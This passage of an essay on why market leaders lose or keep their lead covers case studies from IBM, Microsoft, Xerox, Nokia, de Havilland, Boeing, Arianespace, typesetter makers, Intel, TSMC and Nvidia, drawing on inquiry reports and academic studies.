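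| The firm's reputation | Old business earns | New business earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and reliable | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Fast and experimental | 80 | 25 | 105 |

Two separate companies could each have the reputation that suited them and would together earn $125 million. A single firm has to choose one reputation, and it earns the most by staying careful. Its new business then earns $10 million, while an independent rival could earn $25 million. The firm loses the new market even though its managers made the right choice for the firm as a whole.

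This differs from the replacement effect because the new product need not take any sales from the old one. In the example, a reputation for being fast and experimental costs the old business $20 million because its customers trust it less. The managers of the two divisions will also fight over the shared asset, since no pay scheme can make both of them care only about the firm's total profit, and settling their disputes takes up senior managers' time.

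### IBM's personal computer

IBM dominated mainframes, the large computers that ran companies' central systems. Any division could take an objection to a committee of top managers, which helped IBM coordinate its products but slowed decisions. This process produced the 4300, a smaller computer that was a compromise between what the mainframe division wanted and what buyers wanted, and most buyers chose a competitor's machine instead.

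When IBM decided in 1980 to make a personal computer, its chief executive, Frank Cary, protected the project from internal opposition. Any manager who objected had to travel immediately to headquarters to defend the objection, and for a year nobody did. The team, in Boca Raton, Florida, had less than a year to produce a design, whereas some observers thought IBM's usual process would take two or three years. It bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, published technical details so that other firms could make compatible products, and sold the computer through shops such as Sears. IBM officially forecast just over 200,000 sales, but the first models eventually sold several million. By 1984 the division had more than $4 billion in revenue and, as an independent company, would have been the world's third-largest computer maker.

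As the division grew, it began to cause trouble for the rest of IBM. In 1983 it launched the PCjr, a cheaper home computer with a keyboard that people inside and outside the company ridiculed. A start-up might have considered the PCjr's sales a success, but the mainframe division thought such a public failure damaged IBM's reputation for reliability. IBM's salespeople also objected to losing commissions when their customers bought computers from Sears. In 1983 the PC division lost its direct line to the chief executive, and in January 1985 another division took control of its sales to dealers.

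IBM then ran personal computers much as it ran mainframes. Its new models were reliable, expensive and late, and its rival Compaq was the first to sell a computer with Intel's next processor. IBM tried to regain control with the PS/2, which used a new, proprietary design for connecting expansion cards. Mainframe managers valued the design because it would help personal computers use data stored on mainframes, but most buyers did not need that yet, and their old cards would not fit. In 1988 Compaq and other makers of IBM-compatible computers, known as clones, adopted a rival design that accepted the old cards, and IBM no longer set the standard.

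IBM's lead meets two parts of the test for a squandered lead. It was real, and Don Estridge, who ran the division, argued for a better choice at the time, spending much of 1984 fighting the division's absorption into the rest of IBM. It is less clear that the lead would have lasted if he had won. A simpler explanation for its loss is that IBM had built its computer from parts anyone could buy, so other firms could copy it and charge less. Bresnahan and colleagues reply that IBM needed those parts to enter the market quickly, and that a firm could still gain control of the industry later, as Microsoft did with Windows.

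The dates partly support this explanation, since IBM ended its PC division's independence in 1985 and the clone makers took the technical lead from 1986. But the clone makers might have caught up by then anyway. They had no mainframe business to protect, yet none of them gained the control that Microsoft did. An independent IBM division would probably have kept its technical lead for longer, but could still have ended up as one of many computer makers.

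### Microsoft's browser

A decade later Microsoft had a similar conflict over the web browser. In April 1994 some of its staff proposed making one, but senior managers doubted that anyone would earn much from the internet's open standards. They preferred MSN, an online service that Microsoft would control. Brad Silverberg, a senior manager, secretly organised a small team to work on the internet anyway. By April 1995 Netscape's browser was spreading fast, and the team arranged an evening of web browsing for Microsoft's chief executive, Bill Gates. A month later Gates sent a memo that changed the company's priorities. Microsoft set up a separate internet division, which grew to 4,500 people, and by late 1997 its browser was almost as good as Netscape's.

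The internet division wanted everyone to use its browser, including people with Apple computers or old versions of Windows. The Windows division wanted the browser to work only with Windows 95, to give people a reason to upgrade. It also feared that programs running inside a browser would work on any computer, so customers would need Windows less. MSN suffered too. AOL, the largest internet provider, would distribute Microsoft's browser only if AOL's icon could appear on the Windows desktop, where MSN had enjoyed special treatment. Microsoft agreed, and over the next year many MSN employees quit.

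As long as Netscape was a serious threat, senior managers mostly sided with the internet division. Once Microsoft was winning, they gave the browser to the Windows division, and Silverberg and many colleagues eventually left. Microsoft kept its lead in browsers for years, but it played little part in the growth of search, online shopping or social networks. Bresnahan and colleagues hesitate to call this a mistake, because Windows and Office were "the two largest profit streams ever created".

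The economist Giovanni Dosi thinks they are too forgiving of the managers' choices. In *Comment on "Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope"*, Dosi (2012) praises their history but compares their view of those choices to that of Dr Pangloss, Voltaire's character who believes that everything happens for the best. Dosi thinks established habits and internal politics mattered more than incentives. IBM probably could instead have become a holding company that owned both businesses without coordinating their strategies, although this would have gone against everything its managers believed about IBM.

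Historians can't settle this disagreement for IBM because its top committee left few papers. They rely on second-hand accounts and the recollections of Bill Lowe, who proposed the personal computer and later returned to run the division. Bresnahan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether IBM's managers calculated that absorbing the division would pay or whether the mainframe side won a political fight. Mainframes were selling very well in the mid-1980s, which strengthened that side.

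The evidence on Microsoft is better, because an antitrust case made public many emails and memos from the time. They show that the conflict was real and that people saw it as it happened. But two histories that both ended in retreat can't show how often such conflicts make a firm lose its lead. Both companies also entered other markets successfully, as Microsoft did in video games, and Bresnahan and colleagues suspect that divisions had less reason to fight over shared assets in those markets.

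### Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory

IBM's personal computer team came into conflict with the rest of the company because both sold to the same customers. Xerox's computer researchers, by contrast, had too little contact with the people who made and sold the company's products. In 1970 Xerox, which dominated office copiers, opened the Palo Alto Research Center in California, far from its head office and main factories in the eastern United States. By 1973 researchers there had built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a screen that could display pictures and overlapping windows. They also invented Ethernet, a way of connecting computers in the same building. Xerox made perhaps 2,000 Altos, but used most of them itself or gave them to universities and government offices.

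Douglas Smith and Robert Alexander told the best-known version of this story in their book *Fumbling the Future* (1988). By their account, Xerox turned down a proposal in the late 1970s to sell a version of the Alto and instead backed a simpler word processor from its office products division in Dallas. Steve Jobs of Apple visited the laboratory in 1979, and Apple developed some of the ideas he saw there for its own computers. Xerox launched the Star, a successor to the Alto, in 1981. One workstation cost about $16,000, and most offices needed several to get much benefit. IBM's first personal computer, launched the same year, started at about $1,600.

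The popular story of Xerox usually leaves out the laser printer. Gary Starkweather, a Xerox engineer, began developing it at the company's older laboratory near Rochester, New York, where managers discouraged the work. In 1971 he moved to the Palo Alto laboratory to continue. Xerox launched its first commercial laser printer, the 9700, in 1977. By most accounts, laser printing earned the company billions of dollars, many times what the entire Palo Alto laboratory had cost.

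The laser printer came from the same remote laboratory as the Alto, so distance alone can't explain why Xerox profited from one and not the other. The printer fit Xerox's existing business better. Starkweather had built it around a copier, so Xerox could make it in its factories, service it with its own technicians and lease it to customers it already had. Economists use the term complementary assets for what a firm needs besides the core technology to profit from it, such as distribution, customers, factories or brand. Xerox had these assets for printers but mostly lacked them for computers, and its researchers had little influence over the people who could have built them.

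Cost is a simpler explanation for the Alto's fate. Each one cost more than $10,000 to build, so few people could have bought one in the 1970s even if Xerox had tried hard to sell them. Xerox was years ahead in ideas and working prototypes, but it had no lead in the computer market to lose. The histories also rely heavily on the memories of the researchers, who had reason to blame the head office. These accounts are good evidence that Xerox missed an opportunity, but weaker evidence that it could have led the computer industry.

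### What Nokia's managers did not tell each other

In 2007 the Finnish company Nokia sold about half the world's smartphones. By 2010 its share had fallen to about a third, and in 2013 it agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft. To find out why, Vuori and Huy conducted 76 interviews with Nokia's managers and engineers and with outside experts for *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (2016).

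Nokia knew about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch, and its chief executive raised touch screens at every top-team meeting, but he had trouble getting accurate information about Nokia's own software. Top managers feared competitors and shareholders, so they set very tight deadlines. Middle managers feared their bosses, some of whom had a reputation for shouting. One executive once hit a table so hard that fruit flew off it. Middle managers also feared losing projects or status to colleagues who promised more.

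They therefore agreed to deadlines they didn't believe in and then hid the delays. Some staff exaggerated their progress in demonstrations or concealed poor results from user tests. A supervisor told one manager to move the points on a chart to make the figures look better. Another manager's unit kept quiet about its delay because it expected a different unit to admit to one first, which would give everybody six more weeks. Managers who objected openly could lose out. One had responsibilities taken away and saw top managers trust colleagues who promised the impossible.

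A report can become badly misleading even if nobody tells a large lie. Suppose engineers think a phone needs another 12 months, and each of four levels of management cuts the estimate by a quarter before passing it on. The top managers will hear that it needs less than four months (12 × 0.75⁴ ≈ 3.8).

Such errors affected what Nokia chose to work on. One top manager recalled that phones came out a year or two late, but in meetings people always said they were a month or two from completion. Nobody started improvements that would have taken six months, because that seemed like a long delay. Nokia kept adapting Symbian, its ageing operating system, for each new phone instead of rebuilding it. The top managers knew too little about software to judge for themselves from a prototype how much work remained.

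Information also failed to travel downwards. One top manager did not say publicly that Symbian needed replacing, because he or she feared hurting sales and thought that Nokia's staff had to keep believing in it. Partly as a result, many middle managers saw little danger from outside. Some dismissed the first iPhone as a bad phone because it could not use the fastest mobile networks.

To check these accounts, Vuori and Huy asked people at different levels about the same events and compared their answers with internal documents and with notes and articles written before Nokia's fall. They also explained their conclusions to 23 of their interviewees, and 21 agreed. They sent a summary to 331 current and former managers and particularly invited disagreement. Of the 37 who replied, 34 supported the main findings.

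This is strong evidence that fear was common and that managers hid problems, but weaker evidence that fear caused Nokia's defeat. The interviews took place between 2012 and 2014, after Nokia had clearly lost. The explanation also suited both groups, because top managers could say their staff had misled them and middle managers could say they had been too frightened to speak. And a study of one company can't show what would have happened without the fear.

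The simpler explanation is that Apple and Google had better software. Apple based the iPhone's operating system on the one it had developed for its computers, and Google offered Android to any phone maker. Vuori and Huy's own table of market shares gives this explanation some support, because other established phone makers also lost ground:

| Share of all mobile phones sold | 2007 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
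| Nokia | 38% | 29% |
| Motorola | 14% | 2% |
| Sony Ericsson | 9% | 3% |
| Samsung | 13% | 18% |

Motorola and Sony Ericsson lost a larger proportion of their market share than Nokia did, and it seems unlikely that fear among managers was the main cause at all three. Samsung, which adopted Android, gained share. An article on the website Paul Writer, apparently a popular version of the Nokia study, goes too far in rejecting the view that Nokia was technically inferior to Apple. In the study itself, a senior manager calls the design of Symbian "very antiquated", and a top manager remembers being shocked to learn which operating system the iPhone would use.

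The two explanations are compatible if Nokia was behind in software and fear kept its managers from learning sooner how far behind it was. Honest reports in 2007 might have persuaded them to adopt another company's software well before 2011, when Nokia turned to Microsoft's. Nokia could not have quickly built a better operating system itself, because that takes years. One top manager admitted that he and his colleagues had believed the optimistic reports partly because they found the alternative, making only hardware, "horrible". Nokia may therefore have squandered part of its lead, though even a prompt switch might not have kept it in first place.

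Nokia managed to make a difficult change despite fear, moving from phones to network equipment between 2007 and 2013. Vuori and Huy (2022), in *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making*, describe how other groups helped its top managers contain their emotions during the move. Fear seems to do less damage when leaders can check what people tell them. Vuori and Huy note that Steve Jobs frightened Apple's managers too, but followed the iPhone's development so closely that they would have struggled to mislead him. They expect fear to matter less in industries where top managers can easily see how a product is progressing. The head of an AI company can try a new model personally, so staff would struggle to hide a weak one for long. They might more easily hide poor security or a flaw that appears only in rare situations.

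## Design and safety failures in aircraft and rockets

Some flaws stay hidden even when a company tests its product carefully. The British aircraft maker de Havilland tested the first jet airliner beyond what regulators required, but it lost its lead after two of the aircraft broke up in flight. Boeing later dominated jet travel, then fell behind Europe's Airbus after failures that were easier to avoid. In rockets, Europe's Arianespace lost first place partly because it doubted that a rival's reusable boosters would be profitable.

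### The de Havilland Comet

De Havilland's Comet began carrying passengers in May 1952. It cruised at 35,000 feet or more, about twice as high as other airliners, so the pressure difference between the cabin and the outside air was about 50% greater than usual. In July 1952, Popular Mechanics put Britain's lead in jetliners at three to five years.

On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. According to *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case history from America's Federal Aviation Administration, de Havilland then modified the aircraft to deal with every cause it could imagine, but these did not include fatigue in the cabin. Fatigue is the cracking of metal after thousands of repetitions of a load it could easily bear once. Comets returned to service on 23 March. Just over two weeks later another broke up near Naples, killing 21 people,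 and the British authorities withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

Investigators put a complete Comet in a tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to simulate flights. The cabin split at the corner of a hatch window after about 3,060 flights, real and simulated. Wreckage of the Comet lost near Elba showed fatigue at the corner of a roof opening for a radio aerial. That aircraft had made only 1,290 pressurised flights, and the one lost near Naples had made 900, although de Havilland had expected the cabin to last for 10,000. The Naples wreckage lay too deep to salvage, so the court of inquiry could conclude only that the cause was possibly the same, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1955).

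The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) explains how de Havilland's own tests had missed the danger:

1. The rules required a cabin to withstand 1.33 times its working pressure without permanent damage. De Havilland tested the front section of a cabin to twice the working pressure. It believed, as did the British regulator, that a cabin that survived this would not fail from fatigue in normal use.
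2. De Havilland calculated a stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch near the window corners. This was an average over two or three inches of metal. Investigators later estimated 43,000 at the very edge.
3. Twice the working pressure should therefore have produced a stress of 86,000 at the edge, well above the 65,000 or so that the metal could bear. It didn't break because the metal there stretched slightly and permanently, which spread the load.
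4. In 1953, after regulators had begun drafting rules on cabin fatigue, de Havilland applied the working pressure to the same section another 16,000 times before it cracked. But the earlier stretching had made the corners more resistant to fatigue. The Comets in service had never been through a test to twice the working pressure, so they lacked this protection.

The FAA calls the reuse of that test section the significant misstep. De Havilland's chief structural engineer knew that the first test might have lengthened the section's life, but he thought 16,000 cycles left an ample margin because no Comet had then made more than about 800 pressurised flights. The court accepted this as reasonable given what engineers knew, and found no negligence. In hindsight, using a new section was a fairly obvious safeguard, and British rules required it from 1956, but nobody at de Havilland appears to have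 asked for one in 1953. On this evidence, it is too harsh to say that de Havilland squandered its lead.

The decision to resume flights in March 1954 is harder to defend, because the minister responsible acknowledged at the time that the Elba accident might have had some other cause. Twenty-one people died as a result. The decision is probably not why de Havilland lost its lead, because the Comet would have needed a stronger cabin and a long time out of service whenever engineers found the fatigue.

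The Comet did not return to airline service until October 1958, the same month that the American airline Pan Am began flying Boeing's 707 across the Atlantic. The Comet had been out of service for four and a half years, about as long as the lead Popular Mechanics had described. Boeing could also read the British findings without suffering the accidents itself. The FAA notes that Boeing designed the 707 so that other parts would carry the load if one cracked, while de Havilland relied on replacing or repairing parts before they wore out.

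The 707 was also larger, faster and cheaper to run per passenger than the new Comet. In 1956 Britain's BOAC, the first airline to fly the Comet, agreed to buy 707s. De Havilland would therefore probably have lost first place by the early 1960s even if the first Comets had been sound, although it might have sold many more aircraft before then.

### Boeing's narrow lead over Airbus

Boeing's lead was already weakening in the 1990s. In 1997, during a worldwide surge in orders, it made its first loss in 50 years, according to O'Reilly's *Boeing*, a chapter from a book on management mistakes. Airbus was aiming for half the market for larger airliners. Airbus delivered more aircraft than Boeing every year from 2003 to 2011, and Boeing then regained first place until 2018.

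Boeing's next all-new aircraft, the 787 Dreamliner, entered service in 2011, more than three years late. To share the cost, Boeing had asked suppliers to design and build much larger sections than before, many of which arrived late or unfinished. Boeing engineer John Hart-Smith warned in a 2001 paper that heavy outsourcing could pass the profits to suppliers and leave Boeing with the cost of fixing their mistakes. ASML also bought major components from other firms and became the leader in its industry, so outsourcing alone does not explain the delay. Boeing seems to have had too little control over how the sections fit together. Regulators grounded the 787 for about three months in 2013 after two of its batteries overheated, but the aircraft went on to sell well.

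The 737 MAX did far more damage. In 2011, after Airbus offered its competing A320 with more efficient engines, Boeing chose to put new engines on the 737 rather than design a replacement. Regulators had certified the first 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS on two new aircraft. The pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died.

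The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. The committee found that a single faulty sensor could trigger the plane's MCAS software and that Boeing had wrongly assumed pilots would react quickly. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing also rejected a proposed MCAS warning light, and pilots' manuals did not explain the software.

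Boeing had a commercial reason to downplay MCAS. Airlines wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required that training. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a culture of concealment among the committee's main findings. The most damaging evidence in the committee's report comes from Boeing's own files, which reduces the concern that the Democratic staff who wrote it were too hard on a large company and its regulator.

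Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX had complied with the rules. The Comet had exceeded the rules on pressure testing, although the FAA's case history suggests that it fell short of a more general British rule, which required disastrous fatigue failures to be extremely unlikely. But nearly everyone in the field made the same mistake as de Havilland's engineers, whereas some people at Boeing had seen signs of the danger, and the company could have taken ordinary precautions such as comparing two sensors. The MAX crashes are therefore much closer to an example of a squandered lead than the Comet's are.

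Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA did not let it fly again until November 2020. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, put Boeing's losses in the billions of dollars. The two companies' annual counts of airliners delivered, here to the nearest ten, show how far Boeing fell behind:

| Year | Boeing | Airbus |
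|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 810 | 800 |
| 2019 | 380 | 860 |
| 2020 | 160 | 570 |
| 2021 | 340 | 610 |
| 2022 | 480 | 660 |
| 2023 | 530 | 740 |
| 2024 | 350 | 770 |
| 2025 | 600 | 790 |

Boeing had a tiny lead over Airbus in 2018, not a commanding one, and the grounding of the 737 MAX helped turn it into a large deficit. Boeing delivered only 36% of the two firms' aircraft from 2019 to 2025. The pandemic also hurt both companies in 2020, Boeing stopped delivering 787s for much of 2021 and 2022 because of manufacturing defects, and a strike closed its main factories for weeks in 2024.

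### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX operated by Alaska Airlines as the plane climbed through 14,830 feet. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening where some airlines have an extra exit. Eight people suffered minor injuries, and nobody died.

America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the failure to Boeing's factory. Workers there had opened the plug in September 2023 to repair rivets, and somebody closed it the next day without replacing the four bolts that held it in place. According to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), none of the specialists who were supposed to do this job was working at the time. Nobody had filled in the paperwork required to open the plug, so no inspector knew to check it. The plug then crept upwards over many flights until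 it came off. Michigan Public (2025) reported that even one bolt could have prevented the accident, and that investigators never found out who had closed the plug.

Preventing this failure required no new science. The NTSB found that Boeing had repeatedly had similar problems with records of removed parts, and that the FAA had not made it correct them. After the failure, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, or 456 a year, regardless of how many airlines wanted. Particle News described the cap as still in force in June 2025. The FAA raised it to 42 a month in October 2025.

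### Did the 1997 merger ruin Boeing?

Many critics trace these failures to Boeing's 1997 merger with its rival McDonnell Douglas. They argue that managers from McDonnell Douglas brought a focus on profit that displaced Boeing's engineering culture. Henry Kressel, who did not mention the merger, argued in Asia Times that Boeing had used software to avoid a longer and costlier mechanical redesign because its senior managers had become more interested in finance than engineering. His article wrongly treats the software as an option that airlines could decline, when every MAX had it.

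The House committee likewise discussed the merger as a source of cultural change. It cited a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who checked aircraft on the FAA's behalf, in which 39% of respondents perceived possible undue pressure. The survey is good evidence of pressure at Boeing during the MAX's development, but without a similar survey from before the 1997 merger, it can't show that the merger caused the pressure.

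The timing also fits the theory poorly. The merger took effect in August 1997, when Boeing's factories were already struggling to meet the surge in orders and Airbus was already gaining ground. Also, Hart-Smith, who warned against outsourcing, came from McDonnell Douglas. The A320 was winning orders from some of Boeing's best customers, which would have tempted managers from any background to update the 737 quickly. The merger may well have made Boeing more willing to take that kind of risk, but the evidence that it was the main cause is weak.

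### Reusable rockets

Most rockets fly once and then fall into the sea or burn up. In March 2014 SpaceX was trying to bring back the first stage of its Falcon 9, the large lower part that provides most of the thrust at launch. The Space Review's *Reusability and other issues facing the launch industry* (2014) reports that SpaceX's competitors showed little interest in reuse at a panel that month. Phil Slack, who ran the American company that sold launches on Russia's Proton rocket, did not expect anyone but SpaceX to look at reuse for ten years. Stéphane Israël, the head of Arianespace, said his company was studying it but did not consider it a major priority.

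They had an economic argument. The industry launched 20 to 25 large commercial communications satellites a year, and several companies expected that number to stay flat. Suppose, using invented figures, that a factory costs $200 million a year to run and each booster costs another $20 million to build. Developing reuse costs the equivalent of $200 million a year, each booster can fly ten times, and preparing it for another flight costs $5 million. The yearly cost of N launches, in millions of dollars, is then

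expendable: 200 + 20N

reusable: 400 + 6.5N.

Reuse is cheaper only above about 15 launches a year. At ten launches a year, the expendable rocket costs $400 million in total and the reusable one $465 million. At 100, the totals are $2.2 billion and $1.05 billion. Ariane 5, Arianespace's main rocket, flew about six times a year, so a manager who thought the number of launches was fixed had good reason to reject reuse. Toni Tolker-Nielsen, a director at the European Space Agency (ESA), was still making this argument in 2024.

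United Launch Alliance (ULA), the Boeing and Lockheed Martin joint venture that launched most American military satellites, made a similar calculation. In 2015 it proposed recovering only a rocket's engines, and its chief executive later estimated that a whole booster would have to fly about ten times on average to pay for itself.

At the 2014 panel, only Barry Matsumori of SpaceX argued that lower prices could increase demand. SpaceX landed its first booster in December 2015 and flew one again in 2017. It also created much of its own demand by launching thousands of Starlink satellites, which provide internet access. Public launch records show the result:

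| Launches | 2014 | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (Falcon rockets) | 6 | 13 | 134 | 165 |
| ULA | 14 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Ariane 5 and 6 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Most recent Falcon launches carried SpaceX's own satellites, so these numbers overstate its share of the market for outside customers. But they also show that the market's size depended partly on what the rockets cost. Some Falcon boosters have flown more than 30 times, well past ULA's break-even point.

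Israël of Arianespace believed Europe had to overhaul its launch industry to keep up with SpaceX (Abbugao, 2014, *European satellite chief says industry faces challenges*). In a blog post, Clark (2013) warned that ESA's plan for Ariane 6, which then relied on solid fuel, was a bet that SpaceX would fail at reuse. ESA switched to a liquid-fuelled main stage in 2014, but still did not make the rocket reusable. The Parliament Magazine's *The EU's space ambition has a rocket problem* reports that European leaders have since admitted this was a mistake, and that launching on Ariane can cost up to three times as much as on a SpaceX rocket.

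Arianespace lost its lead for other reasons too. SpaceX was winning customers with cheap expendable rockets before it reused one. Ariane 6 first flew in July 2024, about four years late and a year after Ariane 5 retired. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had cut off the Soyuz rockets that Arianespace also used, and Europe's smaller Vega C was out of service after a failure. A later article in The Space Review describes how the resulting shortage of rockets forced Europe to launch some of its science and navigation satellites with SpaceX.

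A reusable Ariane might have kept more customers, but without a project like Starlink it would probably have flown too rarely to match SpaceX's costs. So Arianespace squandered at most part of its lead. Its clearer error was retiring Ariane 5 before the replacement was ready.

### Why damaged leaders survive

An aviation regulator can ground a leader's entire fleet within days, whereas AI companies have mostly decided for themselves when to pause training or delay a release. If rivals keep working during a stoppage, the leader's lead in time shrinks by roughly the length of the stoppage. The Comet was out of service long enough for de Havilland to lose its whole lead.

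Boeing kept most of its customers through the long grounding of the 737 MAX because only Airbus offered a comparable range of large airliners. Boeing's deliveries fell by about 430 aircraft in 2019, but Airbus's rose by only about 60. Airbus had already sold years of future production, so an airline that cancelled a MAX order would have faced a long wait for a replacement. Most customers waited for Boeing. If ten companies had been able to supply such aircraft, the same accidents might have ruined Boeing.

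Airliners also stay in use for 20 or 30 years. An airline with hundreds of 737s has already trained its pilots and mechanics and bought spare parts, so changing supplier is expensive even after a serious accident. That expense helped Boeing survive, but it encouraged the company to keep modifying a design from the 1960s and to hide how much the MAX differed from it.

Governments protect rocket makers for another reason: they want to launch military and navigation satellites without depending on a foreign company. European Spaceflight's *Falcon 9 Galileo Launch Highlights Ariane 6 Failure* reports that ESA approved an increase in late 2023 that raised public subsidies for operating Ariane 6 to €350 million a year. The subsidies keep Ariane flying, but they also let a launch company fall far behind without having to close.

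## Leaders who kept their lead, and how long losing one takes

Boeing and Arianespace survived serious mistakes because their customers or governments had reasons to stay with them. Other leaders kept first place for decades, occasionally with worse technology than their rivals, but they don't appear in stories of failure.

### Typesetting machines

Tripsas (1997), in *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction*, followed the makers of typesetting machines, which arrange text for printing, from 1886 to 1990 to find out why established firms sometimes survive changes in technology. From 1886, Mergenthaler's Linotype cast each line of text in hot metal. Machines that projected letters onto film arrived in 1949, digital machines that drew letters on a cathode-ray tube in 1965, and laser machines in 1976. Each change made much of the established makers' knowledge obsolete, because the controls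 moved from mechanical parts to electronics and then mostly to software.

According to a set of student notes, Study Smart's *Tripsas (1997)*, incumbents invested in the new technology earlier than newcomers, and almost every firm established in one generation developed a machine for the next. But in all three new generations, incumbents' machines were significantly slower than newcomers' because their engineers relied on routines that suited the previous design. Henderson and Clark found the same handicap in lithography. Even so, newcomers displaced the incumbents in only one generation.

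Tripsas attributes this to complementary assets, which Xerox had for printers but mostly lacked for computers. The typesetter makers had three such assets, but only their typeface libraries kept their value. Their specialised factories suited a single generation of machine, and their sales and service networks mattered less once ordinary offices began buying typesetters. The typefaces were as useful on a laser machine as on a hot-metal one, and Mergenthaler was still licensing some that dated from the 1800s. Tripsas told the UCSB College of Engineering that other firms found these libraries difficult to replicate, and that developing the new technology can be the least challenging part of such a transition.

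Typefaces could matter more to a print shop's profit than speed. Suppose a shop gets 1,000 jobs a month and charges $20 for each. A job costs $10 on the incumbent's machine and $8 on a newcomer's faster one, but 30% of the jobs need a typeface that only the incumbent has. The shop earns $10,000 a month with the slower machine (1,000 × $10) and $8,400 with the faster one (700 × $12). The faster machine earns more only if fewer than one job in six needs the incumbent's typefaces.

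The study shows that a firm can keep its customers for decades after losing its lead in capability. It covers only three transitions in one industry, so it can't show how often complementary assets save a leader. It also ends in 1990, when desktop computers were already taking over the work.

A leader can also try to avoid building worse machines. *The Other Disruption* (2017), which draws on research by Henderson and Tripsas, argues that some incumbents thrive on repeated redesigns. It recommends an integrated organisation as one of three ways to do this. ASML's use of a systems engineer is a small example of such integration.

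### IBM's mainframes

In the early 1960s IBM sold several successful lines of computers that could not run one another's programs. In 1964 it announced a replacement for nearly all of them, the System/360, a family of small and large machines that ran the same software. The project cost about $5 billion, more than IBM's annual revenue, and its operating system was late and full of errors. The new machines also made IBM's best sellers obsolete, so the replacement effect gave IBM a reason to wait. But Honeywell had just announced a computer that could run programs written for IBM's popular 1401, and IBM was likely to lose those customers if it did nothing.

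Customers then spent years writing programs for the System/360, and IBM made sure its later mainframes could run them. Anyone who switched to an incompatible computer had to rewrite those programs. General Electric and RCA gave up making mainframes in the early 1970s. Amdahl and Hitachi avoided this problem by building machines that ran IBM's software, sometimes faster, but both had largely abandoned that business by the early 2000s. IBM launched a new mainframe in 2025, 61 years after the System/360.

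IBM was dominant for a long time, but much of the world's computing moved to smaller machines, and in 1993 the company lost about $8 billion.

### Intel's exit from memory chips

Intel introduced its first successful memory chip in 1970 and at one point had more than 80% of the market. By the end of the 1970s, about a dozen competitors had caught up, according to Andy Grove, later Intel's chief executive, in a passage that Commoncog quotes. A different firm might make the best chip in each generation. Japanese manufacturers then sold high-quality chips at lower prices, and Intel's share fell to 2–3% by 1984, according to the strategy scholar Richard Rumelt's essay *Intel's Fall From Grace*.

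In his memoir, Grove recalls asking Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore what a new chief executive would do if the board replaced them. Moore said a newcomer would get Intel out of memory chips, and Grove suggested they do it themselves. Intel announced the decision to its staff on 10 October 1985, according to The Chip Letter's *Intel's Transformation 2.0*. The company lost $173 million the following year.

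Intel's share was so small that it had little left to give up except its identity. *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's* (Burgelman, 1991) notes that Intel had long seen itself as "the DRAM company", after the type of memory it made. The exit was also less sudden than Grove's story suggests. *Progress model of strategic business exit* (Burgelman, 1996) describes how managers at several levels redirected resources towards more promising products. Intel gave factory space to the products that earned the most per wafer, which were increasingly processors.

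Intel lost its lead in memory but survived because it already had a profitable, growing business in processors. That business succeeded in large part because IBM chose an Intel processor for its personal computer, which nobody at Intel could have counted on when the company started making processors.

### Microsoft's return

Microsoft missed smartphones. It completed its purchase of Nokia's phone business in 2014 and wrote off $7.6 billion of the cost a year later. Microsoft was also late to cloud computing, the business of renting out computing power over the internet. Amazon started its cloud business in 2006, and Microsoft's service, Azure, opened to paying customers in 2010.

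Satya Nadella, who had run the cloud division, became chief executive in February 2014. Microsoft released Office for Apple's iPad the next month and later adapted its database software to run on Linux, a rival to Windows. The Windows division had won this kind of argument against the internet division in the 1990s, but this time the newer business won. Microsoft also had complementary assets, because many companies already bought its server software and could reuse some of those licences on Azure.

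Microsoft recovered its growth but did not regain its position in phones. Azure's revenue passed $75 billion in the year to June 2025, but Amazon's cloud business was still larger. Azure was already four years old when Nadella took over, so the recovery can't be credited to him alone.

A neglected lead can take years to disappear, as Microsoft's did in web browsers. Microsoft released Internet Explorer 6 in 2001, then no major new version for five years. Google's Chrome did not overtake Internet Explorer until 2012.

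### Two leads that still held in 2026

TSMC had a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) reports that Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. On Sutton's measure, the gap between TSMC and Samsung is √72.5 − √5.9, or about 6.1, compared with 1 for a leader with 36% and a rival with 25%. If shares moved only by chance, TSMC's lead would last about 37 times (6.1²) as long as a 36% leader's lead over a 25% rival in the same industry. The calculation covers only ordinary yearly changes in share, and a war over Taiwan or a failed manufacturing process like Intel's could end the lead much sooner.

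Nvidia's lead in AI chips is also very large, although its size depends on the measure. Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* ("Nvidia's 'moat' under siege", 2026) puts its market share at about 90%. Epoch AI estimated in January that Nvidia accounted for just over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to the summary *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). The figures probably differ because Google and Amazon, which account for most of the rest, have mainly used their chips in their own data centres rather than selling them.

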